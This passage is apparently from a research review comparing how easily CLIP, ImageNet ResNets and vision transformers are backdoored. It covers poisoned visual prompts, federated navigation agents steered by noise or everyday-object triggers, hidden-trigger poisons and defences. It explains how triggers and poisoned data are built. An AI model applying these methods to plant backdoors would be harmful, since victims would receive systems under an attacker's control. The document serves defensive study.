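This explanation fits a high ASR and a low one equally well, so it is hard to test unless someone measures trigger quality separately. It also seems inconsistent with the experiment, because CLIP was frozen and only the border was trained, with the same 69,840 parameters for every encoder. *Backdoor Learning Curves* (2021) finds that more complex models are more vulnerable, but complexity there refers to the hyperparameters of the model being trained, and Huang and colleagues kept the equivalent fixed.

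If capacity means encoder size, it doesn't explain the difference between BiT-M and the ImageNet ResNet-50. The two have essentially the same architecture, yet the 4×4 trigger at the centre reached 96.4% on one and 61.6% on the other. Abad and colleagues found AlexNet the most robust of their four architectures, although it has roughly 60 million parameters, several times as many as GoogLeNet.

Other researchers have used capacity to explain the opposite result. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders* (2025) reports that the BadEncoder attack had an average ASR of only 2.2% on CLIP, and suggests that CLIP has too little capacity, compared with the larger encoder EVA, to both learn the backdoor and keep working normally. BadEncoder changes the encoder's weights, so the two results don't contradict each other, but "capacity" can't mean the same thing in both explanations.

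At least two other explanations for CLIP's results seem more plausible and worth testing first. One is that CLIP depended less on its visual prompt to classify clean images. Huang and colleagues mapped class number $i$ of each of the three vision-only encoders to class number $i$ of the new task. Counting from 0, class 1 is the goldfish in ImageNet and the automobile in CIFAR-10, so the prompt has to make ResNet-50 output "goldfish" for cars and also make it react to the trigger. For CLIP they wrote a caption for each class, and CLIP can already match pictures of cars to a caption about cars. Its clean accuracy held up well when they deleted the whole prompt, so nearly all of the prompt could be used for the backdoor. On ResNet-50 the two tasks competed, and clean accuracy was only 55% to begin with.

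The other is architecture. ResNet-50 applies a linear classifier to an average over all positions. If the features near the trigger did not depend on the border, the border's contribution to each class score would be the same with or without the trigger. The attacker could then only use the border to push every image towards "automobile", which would ruin clean accuracy. Deep features in a real ResNet do depend on distant pixels, but the influence weakens with distance, which fits the drop from 84.1% to 17.8%. Self-attention in a ViT has no such built-in limit. BiT-M is a convolutional network and can still be backdoored from the centre if the attacker optimises the trigger, so architecture is unlikely to be the full explanation.

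Huang and colleagues tested one alternative to the arbitrary class mapping, pairing classes by how often the encoder predicts each old class for the new images, and found that distance still mattered. They did not test whether a better mapping would bring ResNet-50 closer to CLIP. Running the central trigger on one of OpenAI's ResNet versions of CLIP would show how much of the gap comes from the transformer.

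### Scale without captions

The Instagram model was trained on images labelled with hashtags, which are text but not sentences. Its vulnerability was between that of ResNet-50 and BiT-M at both trigger sizes, and 26 points below BiT-M with the 2×2 trigger. It should have been the most vulnerable if the quantity of web images alone made an encoder easy to backdoor, because it was trained on nearly nine times as many images as CLIP and 250 times as many as BiT-M.

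Clean accuracy doesn't explain that order either, since the Instagram model was slightly more accurate than BiT-M. ResNet-50 and BiT-M are the most similar pair, and BiT-M, which was trained on more labelled data, was much easier to backdoor. So vulnerability can increase greatly without captions in the training data. However, this is only one pair of models, and BiT-M's training recipe differs from the standard one in more than the number of images.

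In *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness after Fine-Tuning in Image Classification*, Hwang, Cheung and colleagues (2024) studied loss of robustness after fine-tuning rather than backdoors, but their design would also suit a comparison of backdoor vulnerability. They compared ViT-B/16 encoders with different pre-training data. Most had been trained further on ImageNet's 1,000 labelled classes before the test, so they shared a set of outputs. After fine-tuning on a small dataset, models that started from CLIP lost much of their accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of images, such as sketches and cartoons. The loss grew with the size of the pre-training set, appearing at 400 million pairs but not at 100 million, and models trained only on labels did not show it.

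None of this involved triggers, and a model that performs badly on sketches isn't necessarily easy to backdoor. But scale had different effects here in CLIP and in supervised models, so the Instagram result can't rule out an effect of scale within CLIP.

### Finding and removing the backdoored prompt

The encoder also affected how well defences worked, and CLIP did not always fare worst. SentiNet looks for a small region that dominates the model's prediction, then pastes that region onto other images to see whether their labels change too. With the trigger in the corner, it missed 35.2% of triggered images on CLIP and between 0% and 8.3% on the other encoders. With optimised triggers at the centre, it missed 99.7% on CLIP, 74.4% on the Instagram model and 37.1% on ResNet-50. In every miss that Huang and colleagues examined from the corner test, SentiNet had failed to locate the trigger. Grad-CAM,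 the method they used to find important regions, comes from work on convolutional networks, so it may account for some of CLIP's disadvantage.

STRIP blends the input with other images and flags it if the prediction stays the same, as it does when the backdoor is strong. STRIP missed only 3.3% of triggered images on CLIP with the optimised trigger, compared with 87.2% on ResNet-50, where the backdoor was much weaker.

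The backdoor was easiest to remove with CLIP, because it is in the prompt and CLIP can classify images without a prompt. The user can delete the prompt border and keep most of the accuracy. On the other three encoders, pruning enough of the prompt to weaken the backdoor also destroyed the classifier's accuracy. Cleaning the input images reduced accuracy on all four encoders. A denoising network cut the ASR of the corner trigger to below 5% on each, but clean accuracy on CLIP fell from 92.7% to 40.7%.

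Users who do their own training on poisoned data need to find the poisoned images, and freezing the encoder makes that harder. Zhang and colleagues found that poisoned images formed a clearly separate group in the feature space when the whole network was fine-tuned, but that the boundary blurred or disappeared when only a three-layer classifier on top was trained. One defence isolates the training images that the model learns fastest, on the assumption that triggers are easy to learn. None of the first 392 images it isolated had the trigger. Zhang and colleagues used an encoder trained on CIFAR-10, so their results don't show whether poisoned images are easier to find among CLIP's features.

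### Later tests on other encoders

A good follow-up would run one attack on frozen CLIP, SigLIP, DINOv2 and a label-trained ViT of the same size. Published experiments cover parts of this comparison. In *BadBone*, Yang, Wen and colleagues (2026), some of whom also worked on the Huang study, attacked visual prompting again. They still used ResNet-50, BiT-M and the Instagram model, but this time they tampered with the encoder. They expected the method to work on CLIP but left that to future work because CLIP would need a different training loss.

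In *Not All Prompts Are Secure*, Yang, Bai and colleagues (2024) compared encoders with different architectures, all pre-trained on ImageNet-21K. For each frozen encoder, they trained a few extra input vectors and a faint noise pattern that served as the trigger. On CIFAR-100, the ASR was 97.0% for a ViT, 97.7% for Swin (another transformer) and 96.6% for ConvNeXt (a convolutional network). Architecture made no real difference, but the attacker could again tailor the trigger to each encoder, and scores this high could hide a difference.

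The same experiments include an ordinary fixed patch on the ViT. The patch's ASR averaged 88.5% across 17 datasets, ranging from 50.9% on Caltech101, a set of object photographs, to 100% on two datasets of simple rendered shapes. It also lowered clean accuracy by 9 points on average. So a frozen transformer is not always an easy target, which suggests that architecture alone doesn't explain CLIP's near-perfect scores. However, the training sets had only 800 images each, far fewer than Huang and colleagues used.

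*Backbone is All You Need* (2026) attacks detectors of AI-generated images built on frozen CLIP, Swin and DINOv2 encoders. The attacker knows the public encoder and slightly alters a test image so that the detector misclassifies it. DINOv2 was the most resistant, and neither the new attack nor a standard one exceeded an ASR of 62% against it. The paper credits DINOv2's training on both whole images and patches, but no experiment isolates the effect of that training. These attacks do not change the training data, so they measure how easily small changes to an image shift its features. This is more relevant to backdoor triggers that an attacker optimises than to a plain white square.

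### Poisons made for a known encoder

The popularity of a few public encoders also helps attackers who use a known encoder's feature space to compute their poisoned images. In a hidden-trigger attack, for instance, the attacker makes faint changes to a correctly labelled image until the encoder gives it nearly the same vector as an image with the trigger. The user's data then contains no visible trigger and no wrong labels.

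In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (2021), Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues measured how much it helps an attacker to know the user's encoder. They trained a linear classifier on frozen features from 2,500 CIFAR-10 images, 25 of them poisoned by changing each pixel by at most 8 of 255 brightness levels. The encoders were pre-trained with labels on CIFAR-100, a related dataset with different classes. The strongest attack, which targets a single test image and uses no trigger, succeeded 85% of the time when the user had the same encoder as the attacker, and 8.5% when the user's encoder had a different architecture. On TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, the figures were 100% and 10.5%.

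The two backdoor attacks in the benchmark rarely worked. The hidden-trigger attack succeeded 10% of the time with the right encoder and 9.5% with a wrong one, and some of those successes may be ordinary classifier errors. In a reconstruction of its original test, the same attack succeeded 69% of the time, but with more poisoned images, larger permitted changes, a bigger patch and an encoder pre-trained on the same dataset the user trained on. Switching the victim to a ResNet-18 in that test reduced the success rate to 18%. So knowing the encoder clearly helps an attacker change the label of one particular image, but the benefit for hidden-trigger attacks is unproven under realistic conditions.

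Schwarzschild and colleagues also found that attack success varied with dataset size, with no consistent trend, even when they held the poison rate at 1%. Encoders can therefore be safely compared by poison rate only within one dataset of fixed size. Huang and colleagues compared their four encoders this way, but their CIFAR-10 and EuroSAT results are not directly comparable with each other.

An attacker can benefit from a public encoder even if the user has a different one. *Wicked Oddities* (2024) used a self-supervised ResNet-50 only to choose which 500 correctly labelled images should get the trigger. The victim models were vision transformers. On CIFAR-10, this raised the ASR of a patch trigger to 47.2%, from 11.3% when the images were chosen at random. On traffic signs, the patch gained less than a percentage point, but a trigger blended over the whole image went from 26.9% to 54.7%.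 The images that are unusual for their class seem to be partly the same across encoders, whereas the pixel-level changes that Schwarzschild and colleagues tested depended on one encoder's exact features.

CLIP is particularly convenient for this because it can recognise new classes from their names. *Efficient Backdoor Attacks for Deep Neural Networks in Real-World Scenarios* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2023) considers an attacker who can see only part of the victim's training data, perhaps a single class. Ordinary attacks then become much weaker. Li and colleagues attribute this to "entanglement", in which the model learns to rely on the trigger together with the normal content of the poisoned images, but at test time the trigger appears on images with other content.

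To solve this, Li and colleagues added faint noise to the poisoned images until CLIP's similarity scores between each image and the captions of all classes were equal. The noise hides the normal content, so the model being trained has to rely on the trigger. Turner and colleagues distorted their bird images for the same reason, but here the attacker needs only the class names, not a model trained on the victim's data. Li and colleagues also used CLIP to design the triggers. In tests on three datasets and three victim models, their methods more than doubled the ASR in some settings.

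The victims in that study were other networks, so it doesn't show that CLIP itself is easy to backdoor. But avoiding CLIP as an encoder doesn't protect against attackers who use it. Someone who builds on frozen CLIP might be more vulnerable, because noise that hides an image's content from CLIP would affect the same features the classifier learns from. Li and colleagues did not test that case.

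## Navigation agents: ImageNet features compared with CLIP features

Agents that navigate through houses were also easier to backdoor when they used CLIP features than when they used ImageNet features, although the difference was large on only one of two datasets. *Navigation as Attackers Wish?* (Zhang, Di and colleagues, 2022) reports this result and is by a different team from *Secure Transfer Learning*. The two agents it compares are nearly the same apart from their image features, but the comparison doesn't separate the effect of training from that of architecture, because the CLIP encoder is again a ViT-B/32 and the ImageNet encoder a convolutional network.

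### Navigation and federated training

In vision-and-language navigation, an agent must follow a written instruction through a house, for example to walk past the piano and turn right after the hallway. The house consists of panoramic photographs taken at fixed points. At each point the agent receives 36 images covering all directions, and it either moves to a neighbouring point or stops. It succeeds if it stops within 3 metres of the goal. In *Learning to Navigate Unseen Environments*, Tan, Yu and Bansal (2019) trained their agent, EnvDrop, with a mixture of imitation learning, in which it copies the shortest route, and reinforcement learning, in which it tries its own routes and gets a reward for approaching the goal and stopping there.

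Photographs of people's homes are private, so *FedVLN* (Zhou and Wang, 2022) proposed federated training, in which each house is a client that keeps its own data. In each round, a server sends the shared agent to a random selection of houses. Each selected house trains the agent on its own photographs and returns its weight changes, and the server adds a weighted average of these changes to the shared agent. The server never sees the photographs, so it can't check whether a house has poisoned them.

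### One agent with two encoders

EnvDrop turns each image into 2,048 numbers with a ResNet-152, a deeper version of ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet labels. Shen, Li and colleagues (2021) built the other agent, CLIP-ViL, in *How Much Can CLIP Benefit Vision-and-Language Tasks?* They used EnvDrop's public code and settings but replaced the ResNet features with CLIP features, which they computed in advance and kept frozen. In both agents, a recurrent network trained for the navigation task reads the instruction. CLIP-ViL doesn't use CLIP's text encoder, so it lacks the head start that captions gave CLIP in the visual-prompt study.

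Shen and colleagues tried three CLIP ResNets and the CLIP ViT-B/32. The code that Zhang and colleagues released for the backdoor experiments uses the ViT-B/32, as does UCSB-AI's *FedVLN* (2022), the code for the federated framework. CLIP-ViL receives a 512-number feature vector for each image, scaled to length 1, while EnvDrop receives features averaged over image positions. The layers that take these features as input may therefore learn at different speeds even with the same learning rate.

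Zhou and Wang found that EnvDrop navigated best with three training passes over each house's data per round, and CLIP-ViL with five. Zhang and colleagues used five for both, which may also favour CLIP-ViL slightly.

### The attack and its results

Zhang and colleagues used 61 training houses, of which the attacker controlled five. The server picked 12 houses per round, so on average one was malicious. At each step in a malicious house, with 30% probability, the attacker added an image of random noise to one of the views and trained the agent to move towards it, whatever the instruction said. The attacker also changed the reward to $+1$ for choosing that view and $-1$ for any other choice. If all houses had the same amount of data, about 2.5% of the training steps contained a trigger.

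The agent's design suggests how this backdoor could form. Let $g_k$ be the feature vector of the view towards neighbouring point $k$, and let $h$ be the agent's internal state, which combines the instruction with what it has seen so far. Tan and colleagues compute the probability of moving to point $k$ as

$$p_k=\frac{e^{g_k^\top W h}}{\sum_j e^{g_j^\top W h}}$$

where $W$ is a trained matrix. A trigger that shifts $g_k$ by $\delta$ directly changes the score of that view by $\delta^\top W h$. For the backdoor to work, training has to make this number large for almost any $h$, so that the trigger outweighs the instruction. The view's features enter the score linearly, much as they do in a linear probe, so a large trigger displacement should help the attacker here too. But the images also influence $h$, so the agent as a whole is not linear and the budget curves do not strictly apply.

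The ASR is the share of steps with a trigger on which the agent moves towards the view that contains it. Zhang and colleagues tested on Room-to-Room (R2R), where the correct route is always the shortest one, and Room-across-Room (RxR), which has longer instructions and less direct routes. They compared their own attack with BadNets, adapted to navigation, and with DBA, a distributed backdoor attack designed for federated training. In houses that the agents had not seen during training, the ASRs were as follows:

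| Dataset | Attack | EnvDrop (ImageNet ResNet-152) | CLIP-ViL (CLIP ViT-B/32) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R2R | None | 5% | 5% |
| R2R | Zhang and colleagues' own | 68% | 85% |
| R2R | DBA | 57% | 71% |
| R2R | BadNets | 89% | 92% |
| RxR | None | 8% | 9% |
| RxR | Zhang and colleagues' own | 66% | 73% |
| RxR | DBA | 55% | 56% |
| RxR | BadNets | 82% | 79% |

Without an attack, both agents chose the noisy view about equally often, so the backdoor must account for the 17-point gap on R2R. On RxR, the gap shrinks to 7 points for the main attack, almost disappears for DBA and reverses for BadNets. In the houses used for training, the main attack on RxR reached 67% on EnvDrop and 68% on CLIP-ViL, and both other attacks worked better on EnvDrop. The tables give one figure per setting, with no spread between training runs, so differences of a few points may be due to chance.

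### Possible reasons for the gap

Zhang and colleagues do not explain why CLIP-ViL was more vulnerable. It is also the better navigator, and a more capable agent might learn the backdoor better. But its success rate in unseen houses exceeded EnvDrop's by almost as much on RxR (39.4% against 33.5%) as on R2R (53.4% against 46.5%), while the difference in ASR was less than half as large on RxR.

Better evidence comes from the experiments in which Zhang and colleagues raised the number of malicious houses on R2R. CLIP-ViL's ASR mainly levelled off sooner, while EnvDrop's final ASR also rose. Five malicious houses therefore seem to have supplied too little poisoned data for EnvDrop but enough for CLIP-ViL, as expected if the noise moved CLIP's feature vectors further. With at least ten malicious houses, the ASR under various defences was close to 100% for both agents, so any difference in vulnerability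 matters mostly when the attacker controls only a few houses.

Poisoning more steps within each malicious house did not have the same effect. On EnvDrop, the ASR was about the same when 10% or 100% of the steps had a trigger, and higher in between. On CLIP-ViL, a larger share could lower the ASR. Zhang and colleagues suggest that too much poison harms the agent's understanding of the scene, which makes the trigger harder to recognise. Navigation without triggers also got worse once the share reached 50%, by nearly 6 points on EnvDrop and nearly 3 on CLIP-ViL.

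Measuring how far the same noise image moves each encoder's features would show whether this displacement explains the gap. As with the visual prompts, testing one of CLIP's ResNets would also help separate the effect of CLIP's training from that of the transformer. Shen and colleagues have already made this comparison for ordinary navigation. On R2R, their agent's success rate was 48.2% with the ImageNet ResNet-152, 52.6% with CLIP's ResNet-50 and 52.5% with CLIP's ViT-B/32, so the gain came from CLIP's training rather than the transformer. If the ASR also depends on CLIP's training, it would stay near 85% with CLIP's ResNet-50. If it fell towards 68%, the transformer would be the more likely cause of the gap.

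### How the gap changes under defences

A server can try to protect the shared agent by discarding suspicious updates. Zhang and colleagues tested six defences against their own attack. On R2R, CLIP-ViL had the higher ASR under all six, by 9 to 21 points. On RxR, its ASR ranged from 21 points higher under FLTrust, which compares the houses' updates with training on clean data held by the server, to 1 point lower under Bulyan, which filters out unusual updates and trims extreme values.

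Several of these defences made matters worse. Bulyan raised the ASR on R2R from 68% to 77% for EnvDrop and from 85% to 94% for CLIP-ViL. Houses differ so much in layout and style that updates from honest clients can look unusual too, and discarding them gives the malicious ones more weight. FLTrust also hurt navigation when there was no attack, reducing CLIP-ViL's success rate on R2R from 53.4% to 42.1%.

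Zhang and colleagues' own defence, prompt-based aggregation, relies on a backdoored agent ignoring the instruction when it sees the trigger. Training on poisoned data should therefore disturb the layer that links words to views. The defence adds two small trainable vectors just before that layer, one for images and one for text. Each house trains them along with the agent, and the server keeps only the updates from houses whose vectors changed in similar directions. Against the main attack on R2R, this lowered the ASR only from 68% to 64% on EnvDrop and from 85% to 76% on CLIP-ViL. It worked better on RxR, where the ASR fell to 41% and 49% respectively.

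The ASR differed most between the encoders when this defence faced DBA on R2R. It fell from 57% to 29% on EnvDrop but only from 71% to 59% on CLIP-ViL, so the gap grew from 14 points to 30. Comparing only undefended agents can therefore understate how much the choice of features matters. The gap may have grown because the defence removes only some of the poison and CLIP-ViL needs less of it to learn the backdoor. This is a guess, because the published results do not show how many malicious updates got through for each agent.

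### Everyday objects as triggers

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could not easily add image noise to a real house. A physical trigger has to work from several positions and angles. *Everyday Object Meets Vision-and-Language Navigation Agent via Backdoor* (Keji He, Chen and colleagues, NeurIPS 2024) uses a yoga ball, a wall painting and a door as triggers. The backdoored agents stop as soon as they see the object. The attacker controls the whole training process and publishes the finished agent, so this is a tampered release rather than a case of poisoned downstream data.

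He and colleagues tested two agents, HAMT and RecBert, but every attack in the main comparison succeeded 100% of the time on both, so the results don't show which is more vulnerable. They also compared an unmodified encoder with altered versions of it, using HAMT and the yoga ball. They did not compare CLIP with ImageNet encoders, or ResNets with transformers.

With the original encoder, the agent trained by imitation stopped at the ball in 75% of cases. He and colleagues then plotted the features with t-SNE, which shows many-dimensional data in two dimensions. The features of images with the ball were mixed in with those of clean images and far from the text features for "Stop". The researchers concluded that the encoder did not represent the trigger precisely enough for the agent to link it to stopping.

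To fix this, they trained the encoder to move images with the trigger towards the text vector for "Stop". If $f_{\text{trig}}$ is the feature vector of an image with the trigger and $f_{\text{stop}}$ that of the word, the loss is

$$L_{\text{anchor}}=1-\cos(f_{\text{trig}},f_{\text{stop}})$$

Used alone, this loss moved the vectors of clean images to the same place. The agent could no longer tell them apart, so the ASR fell to 2% and the navigation success rate fell from 57.3% to 40.1%. A second loss kept the vectors of clean images close to those from the original encoder. With both losses, the ASR was 100% and the navigation success rate was 56.0%.

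These results support the idea that a backdoor depends on the distance between clean and triggered images in feature space, since the agent's task stayed the same while the encoder changed. The t-SNE plot is weaker evidence because a two-dimensional plot can easily miss a shift along a direction in which clean images hardly vary. The agent learned to stop in 75% of cases with the original encoder, so that encoder's features must have contained usable information about the ball.

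The percentages also rest on little data. The yoga ball test had 52 pairs of routes and instructions, all from one house, and ChatGPT wrote 40 of the instructions as variations on the 12 human ones. However, the agent also stopped in 97% of 99 tests in which He and colleagues pasted the ball into photographs along other routes.

### Routes, rewards and repeated decisions

In navigation, a difference in ASR per step can become much larger over a whole route. An attacker who uses a trail of triggers to lead an agent to a particular room may need it to make five wrong choices in a row. If the choices were independent, the R2R figures for the main attack would give a success rate of about 15% for EnvDrop ($0.68^5$) and 44% for CLIP-ViL ($0.85^5$). These numbers only illustrate the effect, because real choices are not independent and Zhang and colleagues measured single steps. The attack by He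 and colleagues needs to succeed only once, because stopping ends the journey.

The agent also has to reach the trigger. During the attack tests, He and colleagues guided the agent along the correct route so that it would meet the object, and Zhang and colleagues placed triggers at random on 10% of steps. Outside such tests, a better navigator would more often reach an object placed along the intended route. CLIP features could therefore expose an agent to more triggers by improving its navigation, even if it responded to each trigger no more often than an agent with ImageNet features.

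Reinforcement learning can also weaken a backdoor that the agent has already learned. When He and colleagues continued training their backdoored agent with the ordinary navigation reward, its ASR fell from 100% to 73%, while its navigation success rate rose from 56.0% to 66.5%. Adding a reward for stopping at the trigger brought the ASR back to 100% with almost the same navigation success. An attacker who supplies only a tampered encoder could not add this reward, so the backdoor would have to survive the user's own training. These results come from one agent with one trigger, and no such results exist comparing CLIP and ImageNet encoders.

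## ResNet versus vision transformer: architecture, size and how much is retrained

In both comparisons so far, CLIP was a vision transformer and the other encoders were convolutional networks, so architecture could explain some or all of CLIP's greater vulnerability. Experiments that vary the architecture without involving CLIP give inconsistent results about which family is more vulnerable. In one of them, however, the gap between a ResNet and a ViT was larger than the gap between the two navigation agents.

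### How a patch trigger reaches the feature vector

Leaving out constants and the nonlinear step that follows, a convolutional layer computes its output at position $p$ as a weighted sum over a small neighbourhood $N(p)$:

$$z_p=\sum_{q\in N(p)} W_{q-p}\,x_q$$

A convolution's weights depend only on the offset between two positions, and once training ends they are the same for every image. A small square trigger in the corner changes only the outputs whose windows overlap it, and each further 3×3 layer spreads the change a little wider. ResNet-50 then averages the features over a 7×7 grid, so each position contributes 1/49 of the feature vector. If the trigger mainly affects one position, it has to change the features there a lot to change the average much.

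A self-attention layer instead lets patch $i$ draw on every patch $j$:

$$z_i=\sum_j a_{ij}\,Vx_j,\qquad a_{ij}=\frac{e^{q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}}}{\sum_m e^{q_i\cdot k_m/\sqrt{d}}}$$

Here $V$ is a trained matrix, and $q_i$ and $k_j$ are vectors of length $d$ that the network computes from the two patches, so the weights $a_{ij}$ depend on the image. If the class token spread its attention evenly over itself and 196 patches, each would get about 0.5%. But a trigger whose $k_j$ closely matches the class token's $q_i$ can receive most of the attention in a single layer. Fine-tuning on poisoned data can train the network to produce such a match. With a frozen ViT, the trigger has to attract attention through parameters that were not trained to respond to it.

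Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, traced the trigger's route through backdoored ViT-B/16 models. At each of the 12 layers, they computed the average difference between the model's internal vectors for images with and without the trigger. They then added this difference to the vectors for clean images to see whether the prediction flipped to the target class. For triggers with a fixed pattern, adding it to all the patch vectors flipped the prediction from the earliest layers. Adding it to the class token alone had almost no effect at first but became effective within two or three layers. Information about the trigger seems to appear locally in the patch vectors first and reach the class token later.

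The same difference vector accounts for most of the backdoor's effect. When Karayalçin and colleagues removed its direction from the weights of 33 models, the average ASR fell from 97.7% to 6.7%, while clean accuracy hardly changed. This supports the theory's treatment of a trigger as one average shift, at least in ViTs that have already learned the backdoor.

Moving the features of triggered images towards the target class may matter more than drawing attention to the trigger. *MEGATRON* (Gong, Tian and colleagues, 2024) optimised triggers for ViTs in two steps. Random triggers had an attack success rate of 42% to 52% on four datasets. Optimising the trigger so that the last attention layer gave similar outputs for triggered images and images of the target class raised this to between 89% and 93%. Also rewarding attention to the area around the trigger raised it to about 96%. However, the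 first step left little room for improvement, and the paper did not test the second step alone.

Abad and colleagues found that a trigger's position affects its ASR, even though a convolutional network that averages over positions should in principle respond equally to a trigger anywhere. On Tiny ImageNet, triggers in the corners mostly had an ASR near zero, while those in the middle worked much better. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the middle was generally the worst place for triggers narrower than 8% of the image. A ranking of ResNet and ViT at one trigger position may therefore not hold at another.

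### Fine-tuning from the same pre-training data

The closest thing to a controlled test is by Doan, Lao and colleagues (2022), in *Defending Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformer via Patch Processing*. They fine-tuned five networks, all pre-trained on ImageNet-21K, on datasets in which fewer than 10% of the images had a trigger and a false label. Two of the networks were transformers: the original ViT and DeiT, a version with a more data-efficient training recipe. The ASRs for a small square in the corner were:

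| Network | CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 98.5% | 96.5% | 98.0% |
| DeiT | 97.8% | 95.6% | 95.8% |
| BiT (convolutional) | 97.1% | 94.8% | 96.9% |
| ResNet-18 (convolutional) | 97.2% | 94.3% | 96.2% |
| VGG11 (convolutional) | 97.0% | 91.2% | 88.6% |

Doan and colleagues conclude that ViTs are at least as vulnerable as convolutional networks, and perhaps slightly more so to patch triggers. The evidence for that difference is thin, because ViT's ASR is only one or two points higher than BiT's, and DeiT's is lower than both BiT's and ResNet-18's on Tiny ImageNet. VGG11 looks more resistant on that dataset, but its clean accuracy was only 62%, compared with 86% for ViT. With WaNet, a trigger that slightly warps the whole image, every network had an ASR above 98%, too close together to rank the architectures.

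Gong and colleagues tested WaNet on DeiT, their usual victim model. WaNet's attack success rate was 10% on CIFAR-10, 5% on traffic signs, 2% on CIFAR-100 and 69% on Tiny ImageNet, while a patch trigger reached at least 96% on all four. They argue that attacks designed for convolutional networks can perform poorly on ViTs, but Doan and colleagues' version of WaNet reached 98% or more on the same architecture.

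The strength of the trigger is a more likely explanation. Judging by the image-quality scores that Gong and colleagues report, WaNet's warping produced an average squared pixel change 6 to 11 times as large on Tiny ImageNet as on the three datasets where it failed. WaNet can also be weak on convolutional networks. When Abad and colleagues froze most of the network and poisoned at most 2% of the images, its success rate never exceeded 59%.

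### Frozen encoders and hidden triggers

Subramanya, Saha and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformers*, froze the encoder and trained only a linear classifier on ImageNet. They used the hidden-trigger attack, whose poisoned images look normal and have correct labels. For each pair of source and target classes they added 600 poisoned images. That is only 0.05% of ImageNet, but almost a third of the images then labelled as the target class. The results are averages over ten pairs:

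| Encoder | Clean accuracy | ASR | ASR after blocking |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 71.6% | 55.0% | 49.0% |
| ResNet-18 | 66.7% | 41.8% | 42.6% |
| ResNet-50 | 73.9% | 34.8% | 37.2% |
| ViT-Base | 79.1% | 61.4% | 16.4% |
| PatchConv | 80.0% | 38.4% | 14.4% |
| CaiT | 85.3% | 83.9% | 31.0% |

The last column refers to a defence described below. ViT-Base and CaiT, both transformers, were the most vulnerable without that defence. PatchConv, which Subramanya and colleagues group with the transformers, was less vulnerable than VGG16 and ResNet-18, but it is a hybrid that extracts features with convolutions and combines them with attention at the end.

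Clean models had an attack success rate (ASR) of 0% throughout, so ordinary mistakes don't explain the differences. Clean accuracy doesn't explain them well either. CaiT was the most accurate and the most vulnerable, but ResNet-50 was more accurate than VGG16 and had an ASR 20 percentage points lower.

ViT-Base and ResNet-50 differed by 27 points, although neither encoder learned from captions. In the comparison with CLIP, the two navigation agents differed by 17 points on R2R. Using a ViT in place of a ResNet could account for that entire gap, though the attacks were not the same. Subramanya and colleagues' encoders probably also differ in their training recipes, so the 27 points may not all be due to architecture.

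The ordinary visible-trigger attack was tested only on ViT-Base, where it reached 69.6%, so these experiments can't show whether ViTs are also more vulnerable than ResNets to visible triggers when the encoder is frozen.

These results do not support a general ranking of ResNets and vision transformers. Individual transformers are often easier to backdoor than individual ResNets, but the variation within each family is larger than any consistent difference between the two. Differences between individual encoders can also disappear when the attacker optimises the trigger for each one, as in Yang, Bai and colleagues' test of three architectures. Someone choosing between two encoders would learn more from testing both with the same weak attack than from knowing which family each belongs to.

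### Finding the trigger with heatmaps

Transformers and convolutional networks differ more clearly in how well some defences work. Subramanya and colleagues used heatmaps that show which parts of an image most influence the prediction. The hottest region was usually the trigger on transformers, but it was elsewhere on convolutional networks, even when the attack succeeded.

This suggested a simple defence, which is to cover the hottest region with a black square and classify the image again. As the table shows, this cut the ASR on ViT-Base from 61.4% to 16.4% but raised it slightly on both ResNets. Clean accuracy fell by only 2 points on ViT-Base, compared with 10 on ResNet-50. The ranking partly reverses, since CaiT with the defence had a lower ASR than either ResNet. However, the defence assumes that the user knows roughly how large the trigger is, and it lowered CaiT's clean accuracy by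 11 points.

Subramanya and colleagues used different heatmap methods for the two families, which may partly explain the contrast. For convolutional networks they used Grad-CAM and Full-Gradient, which rely on gradients. For transformers they used GradRollout, which combines gradients with attention weights. The PatchConv results hint that attention matters. PatchConv's ASR was close to that of the ResNets, but blocking worked about as well as on ViT-Base, which would be expected if the final attention step makes the trigger easy to locate.

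The contrast also doesn't hold for every attack. Abad and colleagues applied Grad-CAM to ResNet and VGG models trained on images containing a black square, and the heatmaps shifted clearly towards the square. In the hidden-trigger attack, the trigger never appears in the training images, which may make it harder to locate. In Huang and colleagues' study of visual prompts, a defence based on Grad-CAM did worst on CLIP's ViT. The advantage of transformers seems to depend on using a heatmap method suited to them.

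### Dropping and shuffling patches

Doan and colleagues found another difference using PatchDrop, a method that removes random squares from test images. On CIFAR-10 and traffic signs, ViT's clean accuracy fell only slightly when almost half the image was missing, while the ASR of a patch trigger dropped quickly. Convolutional networks lost much more clean accuracy, and the backdoor remained more effective. In several experiments, their ASR even rose as more squares were removed.

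Doan and colleagues suggest that convolutional networks base their predictions on smaller regions, but that probably isn't the whole explanation. If the trigger fits inside one square, removing half the squares removes the trigger half the time on any architecture. A convolutional network that still predicts the target class may be reacting to something else, such as the blank squares.

PatchShuffle keeps all of an image's squares but puts them in random order. This greatly reduced ViT's accuracy on clean images but had little effect on triggers spread over the whole image, such as a faint reflection. Each square still contains part of the trigger, while the object is in pieces. The gap between the two effects was smaller on convolutional networks.

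Doan and colleagues used both findings to build a detector for ViTs. It creates several random versions of a test image and counts how often the prediction changes. Frequent changes under PatchDrop suggest a patch trigger, while unusually stable predictions under PatchShuffle suggest a trigger spread over the image. The user doesn't need to know in advance which kind of trigger the attacker chose.

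Karayalçin and colleagues cite results from BackdoorBench, a public benchmark, in which other defences that work well on convolutional networks do much worse on ViTs. They say that defences that look for unusual attention patterns work well only against patch triggers. Switching from a ResNet to a ViT can therefore make a backdoor easier or harder to catch, depending on the trigger and the defence.

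### ResNets and ViTs within CLIP

OpenAI released CLIP with both ResNet and vision transformer encoders, so the two can be compared with the same text supervision and data. *BadCLIP* (Bai, Gao and colleagues, 2023) attacked two of these models while keeping the encoders frozen. The attacker trains a trigger, which is a noise pattern too faint to notice, along with a small network that turns each image's features into part of the text prompt. The trigger therefore changes both the image vector and the class vectors that CLIP compares it with.

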